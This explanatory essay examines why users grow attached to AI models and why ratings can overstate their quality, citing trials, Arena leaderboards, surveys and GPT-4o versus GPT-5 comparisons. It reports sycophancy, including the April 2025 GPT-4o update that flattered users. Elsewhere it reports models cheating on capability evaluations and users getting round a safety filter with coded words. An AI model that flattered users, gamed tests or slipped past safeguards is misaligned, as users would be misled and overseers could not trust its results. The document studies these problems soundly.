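Controlled trials give less support than one might expect to the idea that a shared history, such as old jokes and past troubles, makes a companion harder to replace. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a questionnaire, and the third's received no information about the user. Average closeness was 4.18 with the summaries and 4.16 with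 no information.

Memory had little effect in the trial by Kirk and colleagues either, though participants noticed it. When asked whether the model seemed to remember them, they gave it 84 out of 100 with memory and 33 without. Memory moved their view of the model about three points away from "tool" and towards "friend", but they didn't like it any more.

Surveys suggest a stronger connection between personalization and attachment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hu and colleagues in which people who felt that a companion's replies were more personal to them were also more attached to it. A warm manner can evidently give people the impression that a model knows them, even if it has no memory. Among Kirk's participants whose model had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalized than those with a cold one.

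Memory may matter more for keeping a bond than for starting one. Many of Lee's interviewees kept extensive records of their relationships, some in Google Docs or Obsidian. They noted milestones and the companion's character traits, removed outdated entries, and used the records to restore the companion after an update. Survey respondents said larger memory limits had deepened their relationships. But these people had been attached for months and already had a history worth keeping, and a five-day trial is too short to build one. If deleting the chat history would upset someone more than switching to another model that had a copy of it, the attachment is probably to the history.

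### A name and a stable persona

A name gives the user something more specific than an app to be attached to. It also makes a change easier to notice, because people expect the same name to have the same character. Some of Lee's interviewees wrote instructions describing the companion they wanted, and one began with a character from a television series. Others preferred to discover the companion gradually, and several let it pick its own name. One person suspected, perhaps correctly, that a companion flirted because it was mirroring its user.

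People work to keep the persona stable. After an update, most of the interviewees tried to bring back the familiar character by repeating "anchor words", their term for certain phrases or shared emotional cues. When that failed, some moved the companion to another company's model by copying over its instructions and memories. One reported that on Grok the companion still said all the same things, though perhaps a little less poetically.

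The closest any trial here comes to isolating the effect of a name is a second experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, with 2,400 people in six countries. One version of the chatbot had a local equivalent of the name Alex, a human emoji, an informal tone and replies that varied in speed. People rated it 0.20 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than a plain version. When it was also warm and sociable, the difference was 0.39 points, but people did not rate it as more competent or intelligent. Any of these features could have caused the differences, so the effect of the name alone is unknown. The researchers also measured impressions after one conversation, not attachment.

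Users can test how much of their attachment depends on the persona by opening a new chat with the same model, with memory and saved instructions switched off. If the model in that chat feels like a stranger, they are attached to a character they helped create, not simply to the model. One of Lee's interviewees was an exception and described the companion as Claude itself.

### Causes that attach people to any familiar tool

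The remaining causes don't depend on conversation. Psychologists and economists established them by studying other objects and decisions, so applying them to AI models is mostly extrapolation.

**Exposure.** In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, invented Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces, some more often than others. People gave higher ratings to the ones they had seen more often, even though these weren't paired with anything pleasant. Akbulut and colleagues found something similar with AI. In all three groups, closeness rose by about 0.15 points with each daily session, and ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14. This suggests an exposure effect but doesn't establish one, because the topic changed every day and participants may have learned to ask better questions. Exposure didn't raise liking in every trial. Kirk's participants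 grew less fond of the warm versions, and in Ibrahim's three-week study only the feeling of being understood increased. Users can suspect exposure if a rival model's answers seem wrong at first but fine after a week, even though the answers haven't changed.

**Labor.** People who had assembled a plain storage box offered 63% more for it than others offered for an identical preassembled box, a finding Norton, Mochon and Ariely called the IKEA effect. Users also build saved instructions, memory files and anchor words, so they may overvalue a model they have spent months setting up. None of the studies above tested this, and attachment could instead lead people to do more of this work. Lee's interviewees who preferred to discover their companions also became attached, so elaborate customization isn't necessary for attachment.

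The invented editor can separate how much they value their original work from the effort of repeating it by imagining that a colleague offers to do the two days of rebuilding for model B, to a standard the editor accepts. If the editor still doesn't want to switch, those two days weren't the real obstacle, and pride in the original work may be part of the reason.

**Status quo bias.** Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave people decisions such as how to invest an inheritance, and found that an option became more popular when it was described as the existing arrangement. By extension, a user may keep a model because it is the current one and call that a preference. But when an app changes its default, as ChatGPT did with GPT-5, the bias can favor the new model, because doing nothing means accepting it. Status quo bias is therefore a poor explanation for the campaign to bring back GPT-4o. It fits a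 case like the editor's better. The editor can test for it by imagining fourteen months with B and only a few afternoons with A, then asking whether switching to A would be worth the trouble. A "no" suggests that habit explains much of the preference.

**Reactance** is the psychologist Jack Brehm's term for the resistance people feel when someone takes away a choice they thought was theirs. It often makes the lost option more attractive. The protests over GPT-4o look like reactance because they included complaints about lost choice. Lee's interviewees invented ways around new restrictions, such as saying "glow" instead of "love" to avoid setting off a safety filter. Grief would also explain these reactions, though. To separate the two, researchers would have to take a model away from some users and persuade others to give it up, and none of these trials did that.

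Akbulut and colleagues mention reactance as a possible explanation for a different finding. After the first session, people were less willing to take advice from the personalized chatbots, perhaps because a chatbot that seemed to know them felt intrusive. The researchers add that those chatbots had different instructions, which may explain the result instead. Users can recognize reactance by its timing. Someone who hadn't opened a model for weeks and began to need it on the day the company announced its withdrawal is probably reacting to the announcement.

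### Do people attach because the model helps them?

A simpler explanation for all of this is that people become attached to a model because it helps them. This fits how Lee's interviewees started, by asking for help with job applications and work advice. They also said their companions made them less lonely, helped them manage their emotions and gave them a place to talk without judgment. A person who gets through a hard year with a model's help has a good reason to be fond of it, and bias isn't needed to explain that.

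Helpfulness alone doesn't explain the attachment people formed in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The warm versions left people sadder at the end of the week and made them feel more understood, but people rated them no more helpful, and their test scores were about the same. People who discussed personal matters also relied on the model 8.6 points more than people who discussed politics, yet rated it 4.3 points less helpful. This second comparison is less convincing because one of the questions about reliance was whether people wished they could bring their problems to the model between sessions, which fits a conversation about a career better than one about government policy.

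The results from Ibrahim and colleagues are more mixed. In one of their studies, people who had talked to the affirming version rated its emotional support higher than people who had talked to the neutral one, but not its practical advice or new perspectives. This favors feeling understood over practical help as the explanation. In the three-week study, the affirming version also narrowed the gap between how inclined people were to seek advice from the AI and from friends and family. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of that effect, and the perceived helpfulness of the conversations for 48%. The two shares overlap, so they don't show that only one factor mattered.

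These results show that a model's manner can increase attachment without any increase in help, but not that help is unimportant. In Kirk's trial the warm versions raised sadness by six points, but the average rating for each measure of attachment was above 40 out of 100, so most of the attachment people reported can't have come from the difference in warmth. Some of it may well have come from help. Nobody has yet tested this by making a model more capable while keeping its manner the same and then measuring attachment, so nobody can say how much of a typical attachment comes from help.

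The invented editor probably has both kinds of attachment. Of the last 50 conversations with model A, 38 were about drafts and 12 had no task. If the editor is attached to A because it edits well, they should welcome an equally good edit from B just as much when they don't know which model made it. For the other 12 conversations, the question is whether the editor would have been glad to have them with any model that listened as well as A.

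## Why a model can seem better than it performs

The invented editor could be wrong that model A edits better than model B even without any attachment to model A. Experiments suggest two common causes. People judge a model partly by what they expected of it, and they think more highly of a model that agrees with them.

### What people expect of a model

An expectation effect is a change in a user's rating of a model caused by what the user has heard about it rather than by its output. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect by misleading some people about which model they were using. They recruited 162 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person worked with one of six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-5 or one of three Claude models of increasing capability. Beforehand, everyone saw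 a page that named a model and scored its reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them. Another third read about a better model from the same company, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. The rest read about a weaker model than the one they used.

Participants then did three tasks with the model's help. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and turned sets of letters into funny phrases, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. The best entry in each task won $10. Before and after the tasks, participants rated how useful and easy to use the model was and how intelligent it seemed. These were the average ratings before use:

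| Description of the model | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Understated | 3.96 | 4.79 |

Most of the gap in perceived intelligence in this study comes from the understated descriptions. People who read one rated their model 0.54 points lower than people who read an accurate description. An overstated description raised the rating by only 0.13 points, which could easily be due to chance.

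One sentence in the paper's account of the procedure is probably a mistake. It places these first ratings before the description page, in which case the page couldn't have caused the gap. The rest of the paper places the page first, and chance alone would produce such a large gap in intelligence ratings less than once in a thousand studies.

After the tasks, people who had read an understated description raised their ratings, and people who had read an overstated one lowered theirs. The less accurate the description was, the more their ratings changed, so people did notice something about the models they were using. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. A remaining gap would be striking, because the people with overstated descriptions had weaker models on average. But this is the least secure of the paper's main findings, because the paper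 doesn't report the average ratings after use or a test of the remaining gap.

The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used. GPT-5 graded each entry on a five-point scale, and each step up in model capability raised the grade by 0.44 standard deviations. Believing they had GPT-5 didn't noticeably improve people's work. The description had a much smaller estimated effect (0.14), which is compatible with no effect.

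Morabito and colleagues then asked what predicted how much a person's opinion of the model changed. The grade for the person's work did not reliably predict the change in usefulness ratings (standardized coefficient β = −0.01) or intelligence ratings (β = 0.11). Whether the model had met the person's expectations predicted both changes well (0.47 and 0.50), as did how much the person's confidence in doing the tasks with it had grown (0.47 and 0.36). A coefficient of 0.47 means that people who were one standard deviation higher on the predictor changed their opinion by 0.47 standard deviations more.

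These results don't establish that people ignore how good the work is, because the grades were noisy. When three people graded a sample of the same entries, the correlation between GPT-5's grades and their average was 0.301, and the people agreed with one another no better (0.298). Averaging over many entries removes enough noise to show that better models produced better work, but a single grade is a poor measure of what a participant achieved, which hides any connection with their opinion. The two measures that did predict opinion also had an advantage, because they came from the same person in the same session as the opinion. A participant in a good mood would have scored higher on all three.

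The study also can't show how long an expectation lasts, because each person took part in only one session. The groups differed most in the letter game, which was the most open-ended task and always came last. Expectations may matter more when there is no right answer, or their effects may build up over a session, but the fixed order makes it impossible to tell which. The researchers found no sign that frequent chatbot users were less affected than others.

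Expectations may also change how people work with a model. In the letter game, people given overstated descriptions of their model sent more and shorter messages, and the phrases they submitted were about twice as close to the model's own wording as those of people given understated descriptions. People given understated descriptions wrote longer messages and contributed more ideas of their own. Some of this may reflect the real models, since a person whose model keeps giving poor answers would likely re-send short requests. But it suggests that people who compare two models from memory are partly remembering their own work if they put more effort into one of them.

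In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 people in the United Kingdom to choose between two versions of a fictional model called GREGALE, one with five stars for performance and the other with three. Some participants also saw an energy label, which gave the five-star version an F and the three-star version a B. The label raised the share of people who picked the more efficient three-star version from 4.7% to 39.3%. Among the 173 people who saw the label, those who picked the three-star version were less satisfied than those who picked the five-star version (a median of 5.33, compared with 6.00) and thought its answers were worse (5.00, compared with 5.33).

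Both versions were GPT-4o mini. Klesel and Messer call the result a placebo effect, which is the most natural reading. However, participants chose their own group, and those who care about energy use may be more critical of AI to begin with. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the green label from that of the two missing stars. Morabito's study assigned people at random, so it is better evidence for the same conclusion. Klesel and Messer's setup is closer to everyday use, though, because companies give their models names like "Pro" and "mini" and let people choose from a menu.

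Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026), in *From Expectation to Evaluation*, also found the effect in judgments of advice. In two experiments with 1,260 participants in total, they used a short statement to raise or lower expectations, then asked for ratings of equally good suggestions. People gave better ratings when their expectations were higher, and they seemed to adjust their judgments without being aware of it. Language models that rated the suggestions showed a similar bias. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, found that both people and language models trusted the same text more when it was labeled as written by a human than when it was labeled as written by an AI. Asking a third model whether A's edit or B's is better therefore doesn't avoid the problem unless the editor first removes the names.

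Morabito and colleagues conclude that the votes behind public leaderboards partly measure voters' expectations. This applies less to leaderboards that hide the models' names until people have voted, although an answer's length and style can still sway those votes. It applies fully to someone like the invented editor, who always knows which model is answering. The editor has had fourteen months to correct a mistaken expectation of model A, but only a few afternoons to correct one of model B. If the editor first thought B was the weaker model, the expectation of B is probably the more mistaken of the two.

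After fourteen months, the editor knows how to phrase a request to model A and what to check in its answers, and feels competent using it. In Morabito's study, people whose confidence grew came to think better of the model, but confidence was only weakly correlated with the quality of their work (0.21). People also misjudge how much time AI tools save them. Some of the quality the editor sees in model A may be the editor's own skill at using it. That skill is a good reason to stay with A for now, but it doesn't show much about which model edits better.

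### Why agreeable replies get high ratings

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Training can produce it even if nobody wants it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score *r*. The scores are set so that the probability of a person preferring reply 1 to reply 2 is

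1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

The developer then adjusts the assistant's model so that its replies get higher scores.

Suppose that people choosing between two equally accurate replies pick the more flattering one 55% of the time. To match those choices, the reward model has to score the flattering reply higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. This bonus is small, but flattery is easy to add to almost any reply, while accuracy may be hard to improve, so training that raises the score will tend to add flattery. The bonus is likely to be larger when the people comparing replies can't check the answers, because they have less else to judge by. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the subject describes the result as replies that exploit evaluators' quirks to look preferable without being any better.

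One example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had been trying to improve the model's default personality. OpenAI trains its models using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT replies, and this time it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Willison (2025) found that explanation rather thin, but quotes its admission that the replies had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

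OpenAI said that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This is the company's own diagnosis, not an experimental result, but it fits the way the training works. A thumbs-up records how one reply felt at the time. A person may enjoy hearing that an idea is brilliant and approve of the reply, then trust the praise less after hearing it about every idea that week. Anyone who judges a model by adding up pleasant moments makes the same mistake.

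The best evidence on how flattery affects ratings comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science. To measure how common flattery is, they first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong, yet the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. In one example reported by The Decoder, a person had hung their trash on a tree in a park with no trash cans. The most popular human answer was that visitors to a park without cans are expected to take their trash home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no cans.

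Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. The model was sycophantic for half of them. The table shows how much the sycophantic model changed participants' answers in this experiment, on scales from 1 to 7.

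| Answer after the conversation | Effect of the sycophantic model |
|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 points |
| Trust in the model's capability | +0.43 points |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 points |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.61 points |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +1.03 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 points |

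In the other two experiments, affirming replies raised quality ratings by 0.64 and 0.90 points. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". So a person who likes a model because it flatters them may sincerely say they like it because it is unusually fair.

Higher ratings for an affirming reply don't prove that participants were mistaken, because advice about a quarrel can't be checked against a known right answer and a Reddit forum can be wrong. But participants also rated the affirming model as more capable, and agreeing with someone about a quarrel is weak evidence of that. The experiments had no neutral version, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. They compared affirmation with disapproval, so part of the difference in ratings may come from people marking down a model that criticized them.

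In one of the experiments, expectation and flattery both raised people's ratings of AI replies. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although an AI had written all of them. Participants rated quality 0.64 points higher when they believed a person had written the reply, and 0.90 points higher when the reply took their side.

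Another experiment separated agreement from a friendly tone by testing both affirming and critical replies in two styles, one warm and informal and the other neutral. Style had no reliable effect on ratings of quality, trust in the model's capability or willingness to return. Warmth also didn't raise ratings of helpfulness in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. Friendliness seems to make a model pleasant without making it seem more competent, which agreement can do.

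People may be better at separating how much they like a model from how much they value its advice when they can compare models directly. In the experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, participants could compare three versions, and those who preferred the affirming one didn't especially value its advice. Cheng's participants each saw only one kind of reply. The two studies also asked different questions, so this is only a possible explanation for their different results.

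The invented editor can test how reliable model A's praise is. The editor takes ten sound drafts, adds ten in which a colleague has planted a serious flaw, such as an ending that contradicts the opening, and asks A whether each one is ready to print. Suppose A approves nine of the sound drafts and eight of the flawed ones. Only 9 of the 17 drafts it approves are sound, or 53%, which is hardly better than the 50% in the full set. Suppose model B, given the same drafts, approves seven sound ones and two flawed ones. Then 7 of the 9 drafts it approves are sound, or 78%. Twenty drafts give only rough figures, but in this case B would be more useful to ask, even though it is less encouraging.

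### Whether a warm model is less accurate

Developers often train their models to be warm, which can make the models less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping their meaning and factual content the same. They trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

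The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. In the paper's results, the warm versions' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, although its abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points. The difference was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives the example of someone asking whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models answer that this is a hoax, but a warm one began by calling coughing "an interesting response".

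Warmth itself, rather than the extra training, seems to cause the additional errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, their error rates stayed about the same or fell. The warm replies were also shorter, but their length explained very little of the increase in errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. A friendlier personality setting in an app might therefore also lead to more errors, though the researchers didn't test one.

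Four of the five warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a buyer who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem.

The study compared each model with a warmer version of itself. It doesn't show that the warmer of two companies' models makes more mistakes, so the editor can't infer from model A's kindness that it is less accurate than model B. Companies may also use better methods than the ones in the study. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but they don't know whether either approach would preserve both.

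The study also didn't include user ratings of the answers, so it doesn't show directly that people overlook a warm model's errors. They might, though, because someone who asks a medical question usually doesn't know the answer and so can judge the reply's tone much better than its content.

### When manner is part of quality

A user could object that manner isn't a source of error. If someone talks to a model for comfort, a comforting manner is what makes the model good, and it would be odd to call a preference for that manner a bias.

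The objection is right about comfort and about conversation for its own sake. Measured quality depends on the task, and if the task is to make a person feel less alone for half an hour, the person's own report is the best measure. This holds even if there is an expectation effect, because someone who finds a model more soothing after hearing that it is kind is still soothed. People also want different things from a conversation, so one person's favorite manner may not suit another. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* made a similar point after the rollback, saying that no single default personality could suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT every week.

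Someone who makes this objection doesn't have to defend flattery. In Cheng's experiment, affirmation made people more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to apologize, but a friendly tone did not. A model can in principle be kind to someone while telling them that they were wrong. In practice, though, kindness and affirmation tend to come together. Cheng and colleagues changed the style of replies while keeping their position fixed, but when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm, the content of their answers changed as well.

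The objection fails once a conversation that began as comfort turns to a question of fact or a decision. Someone who is miserable and asks about the dose of a medicine needs the right number, and the warm models lost the most accuracy when users were sad. Someone who wants to be consoled after a quarrel may come away more certain of having been right and less willing to make peace, which may leave the relationship worse a month later even though they felt better that evening. Cheng and colleagues measured only people's intentions, so it is unknown how often this happens. Still, even a person who uses a model purely for comfort has some reason to ask how things went afterwards as well as how the conversation felt.

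Manner can also matter at work. If the hypothetical editor forwards a model's comments to a nervous first-time author, kindness is part of the job, and the editor should include it in the criterion before comparing the models. But the editor's criterion was which edit they would rather print, so nothing model A writes to them around the edit, such as a compliment on the choice of story, should count. For the 12 of the last 50 conversations that had no task, the editor can reasonably prefer A for its manner alone. But if one of those turned into a discussion of whether to quit the magazine, the editor would need to know whether A would have encouraged either choice.

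## What published comparisons can and cannot settle

The invented editor can start from existing comparisons, which cover most popular models. These are mainly benchmarks, public votes between unnamed models, and satisfaction surveys. A benchmark score is evidence of quality on the tasks in the test. Votes show which answers people like when they don't know which model wrote them. Surveys show how content people are with products they chose themselves, which is closer to enjoyment than to quality.

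### Benchmarks with checkable answers

For some tasks, a computer can check a model's answers, so a warm tone or a famous name can't raise the score. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) mentions two well-known examples, MMLU and HumanEval. MMLU consists of questions from 57 academic subjects, and HumanEval runs the code a model writes to see whether it passes a set of tests.

The scores cover only what a computer can check, so a model's success in mathematics or coding is weak evidence that it can edit a feature article without changing the author's meaning.

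The scores can also be too high. Models may have seen the questions during training, which is why some testers keep theirs private. Models may also cheat. The UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has instead exploited a flaw in the task or its environment.

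A score may also come from a setting the user doesn't have. When GPT-5 came out, VentureBeat reported that it scored 74.9% on real-world coding tasks, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4o. VentureBeat also reported 80% fewer factual errors, but only when GPT-5 used its reasoning mode. ChatGPT's router sent many messages to a version without that mode, so some users may not have seen that improvement in their own answers.

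### How public votes become a rating

The best-known public vote is Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The names appear only after the vote, so voters have little chance to favor a model for its reputation.

Arena's operators turn the votes into ratings with a formula like the one developers use for reward models. If two models have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the probability that a voter prefers the first is

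1 / (1 + 10^((*R*₂ − *R*₁)/400)).

The operators choose the ratings that make the votes they collected most probable. Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model with a 10-point lead should win about 51% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. The formula also predicts results for models that voters have never compared directly. If voters prefer X to Y 60% of the time, and Y to Z 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. Multiplying them gives 2.25 to 1, so X should beat Z about 69% of the time.

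This works only if people roughly agree on a single scale of quality. Awan and colleagues object that they don't, because people weigh accuracy, speed, style and cost differently. A highly rated model can therefore still be a poor choice for someone with unusual work.

The ratings are still useful for checking how bold a personal claim is. The invented editor predicts that model A will win on eight drafts in ten. To win that often across all voters, A would need a lead of about 240 points. Suppose its actual lead is 30 points, which means voters prefer it about 54% of the time. The editor could still be right, since few voters edit magazine features, but now needs a reason to expect A to be so much better at this task than at most others.

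Voters also tend to favor long answers with headings, bold text and lists. To adjust for this, the operators estimate how much each of these features helps an answer win. For length alone, the logarithm of the odds that the first answer wins is

*s*₁ − *s*₂ + *γd*,

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the strengths of the two models, *d* is the difference in length divided by the combined length, and *γ* measures how much voters reward length. Suppose that two models are equally strong, their answers have 600 and 400 words, and *γ* is 1. Then *d* is 0.2, and the longer answer wins 55% of the time. Without the adjustment, the wordier model would get a higher rating for those extra wins.

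Adjusting for length and formatting can go too far if answers are longer because they are more complete. It also won't stop a model from gaining votes by agreeing with people, and agreement raised ratings of quality in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

### The dispute over Arena's fairness

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that Arena favored large companies. Arena had let some of them test many versions of a model privately and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Large companies also received far more voting data than others. In their experiment, training a model on Arena data roughly doubled its win rate on a benchmark designed to resemble Arena.

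The operators replied that every company was welcome to submit more models, and that it isn't unfair to one company if another chooses to test more. They also pointed out that the benchmark in the training experiment used a language model, rather than Arena's human voters, to decide which answer was better.

The second reply is a good reason not to assume that Arena data would double a company's success with real voters. The first reply addresses the complaint about access but not the problem of selection. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest-rated version will look about 20 points better than it is. New votes on the released version should gradually remove this error. But if the versions really differ, the company can also pick the one that best suits voters' tastes, and more votes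 won't remove that advantage.

Users should also check which version of a model received a rating. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high Arena rating for an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, but released a different version for people to download.

### What satisfaction surveys measure

Awan and colleagues collected 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. They compared products using answers from the 237 people in the second of two rounds. Average satisfaction was 3.80 out of 5 for Claude, 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and 3.51 for Gemini.

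The similar ratings of the top three products don't show that they work equally well. Only 45 people rated Claude, so its true average among such users could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5 to 4.1. People who dislike a product also tend to stop using it, which leaves the satisfied ones to answer surveys. And respondents rated whole products rather than particular models, and the companies have since replaced most of those models.

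Ratings differed more for particular kinds of work. For technical and analytical tasks, Claude's users rated it 4.00 on average, while Gemini's users rated Gemini 3.19. ChatGPT got its best rating, 3.89, for learning and research. These ratings are more useful than overall satisfaction to someone choosing a model for one job, though they are still users' impressions of quality.

The most important gap for judging a preference was between two groups rating the same product. The 100 people whose first AI chatbot was ChatGPT gave it an average satisfaction rating of 4.16, while the 39 who had started with another gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge other chatbots against their first. People who started elsewhere may also have already found a favorite and used ChatGPT only for odd jobs. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one, the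 average rating depends heavily on which users are surveyed.

Respondents also described what frustrated them most. Of 170 answers, 38 mentioned made-up facts and only five mentioned sycophancy. Sycophancy could still be common, because people don't complain about faults they don't notice, and Cheng's participants often described flattering models as fair or objective.

### GPT-4o against GPT-5 with the names hidden

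Users who complained in August 2025 that GPT-5 was cold knew which model they were talking to. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, tested the complaint with the model names hidden. It paid 490 evaluators to judge 850 conversations on personal topics, such as sensitive life advice, venting and casual chat. Evaluators wrote their own messages, and both models answered under labels that Surge shuffled each time. The evaluators then marked each model for problems such as excessive length, poor emotional intelligence or flattery, and explained their marks in writing. They spent an average of 53 minutes per conversation, so their judgments were much more careful than a casual vote.

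Evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and had no preference in 9%. A lead this small could be due to chance, so Surge's description of it as a "clear preference" for GPT-4o is too strong. On Arena's scale, the lead would be less than 20 points.

The written comments are more informative than the totals. Evaluators often found GPT-4o's wording more natural and its replies more emotionally intelligent. One felt GPT-4o had sensed a vulnerability that GPT-5 missed, although GPT-5's advice was useful. But evaluators thought more than half of both models' replies sounded robotic. They also criticized GPT-4o for ending conversations abruptly, which made some feel it wanted to get rid of them. GPT-5 offered to continue more often, usually with the same stock phrase.

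Evaluators found at least some sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's replies and 2% of GPT-5's. In one conversation with a person frustrated by a lack of success in dating, GPT-4o mostly offered reassurance, while GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback. The evaluator preferred GPT-5 because they had wanted practical advice.

So people with no particular loyalty to GPT-4o noticed some of the coldness that its supporters described, which means the complaint wasn't only a reaction to losing a choice. But almost as many judgments favored GPT-5, even on the personal topics where GPT-4o should have had its greatest advantage. This gives little support to the claim that GPT-5 was worse company for people in general.

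Surge funded the study itself and didn't work with any AI developer on it. It benefits if developers believe they need human evaluators, but that gives it no obvious reason to favor either model. A more important limitation is that the evaluators had no shared history with either model, so the study can't show how GPT-4o compared for someone who had confided in it for a year.

An anonymous developer also built a website where anyone could compare the two models. Visitors chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, read two unlabeled replies in each and picked the one they preferred, and then learned which model they had favored. According to VentureBeat, a slight majority of those who posted their results on social media had preferred GPT-5.

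The site is much weaker evidence than Surge's study because nobody published the full results. People may have been more likely to post results that surprised them or supported their side of the argument. The developer also told both models to write short replies without formatting so that visitors couldn't recognize them. This made the test fairer in one way, but it removed some of the expansiveness that GPT-4o's supporters missed, so someone could prefer GPT-5 on this site and still find it colder in ChatGPT.

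### Whether the newer models lost empathy

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested a more specific complaint, that OpenAI's newer models had less empathy. For each of 14 conversations, a clinical psychologist wrote ten messages from an imaginary user. The subjects included grief, panic attacks, loneliness and suicidal thoughts. The researchers ran every conversation five times with each of GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, for a total of 2,100 replies. An LLM judge scored the replies from 1 to 10, with empathy defined as recognizing, reflecting and validating the user's emotions.

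| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The empathy scores were so close that chance could explain the differences. The newer models were better at recognizing a crisis but slightly more likely to give advice that should have come from a professional. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for recognizing the crisis in its second and third replies. GPT-5-mini never averaged below 7.8 in that conversation. But in the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

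Keeman and Keeman's experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that users mistook this change in safety for a loss of empathy. They tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that users complained about. They also told all three models to "be warm", which may have hidden a difference in how warm the models are without that instruction. The first author founded the company that makes the LLM judge, and nobody has yet checked the judge's scores against those of human experts.

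Keeman and Keeman's study included no users, so its explanation of what users felt is a guess. They suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more and that users remembered the best ones. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it never inspired the same devotion. They say this is because few ordinary users talked to o4-mini, which is plausible but untested.

The study is evidence against the claim that newer models stopped recognizing people's feelings. It is much less relevant to whether they sounded cold, because a reply can correctly identify someone's grief and still read like a leaflet. Some of Surge's evaluators made a similar complaint.

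### Errors that users seldom notice

A lonely person talking to GPT-4o would probably have noticed its warmth but not its failure to recognize a crisis. Other important differences between models are just as hard to notice in ordinary use, so published tests are especially useful for finding them.

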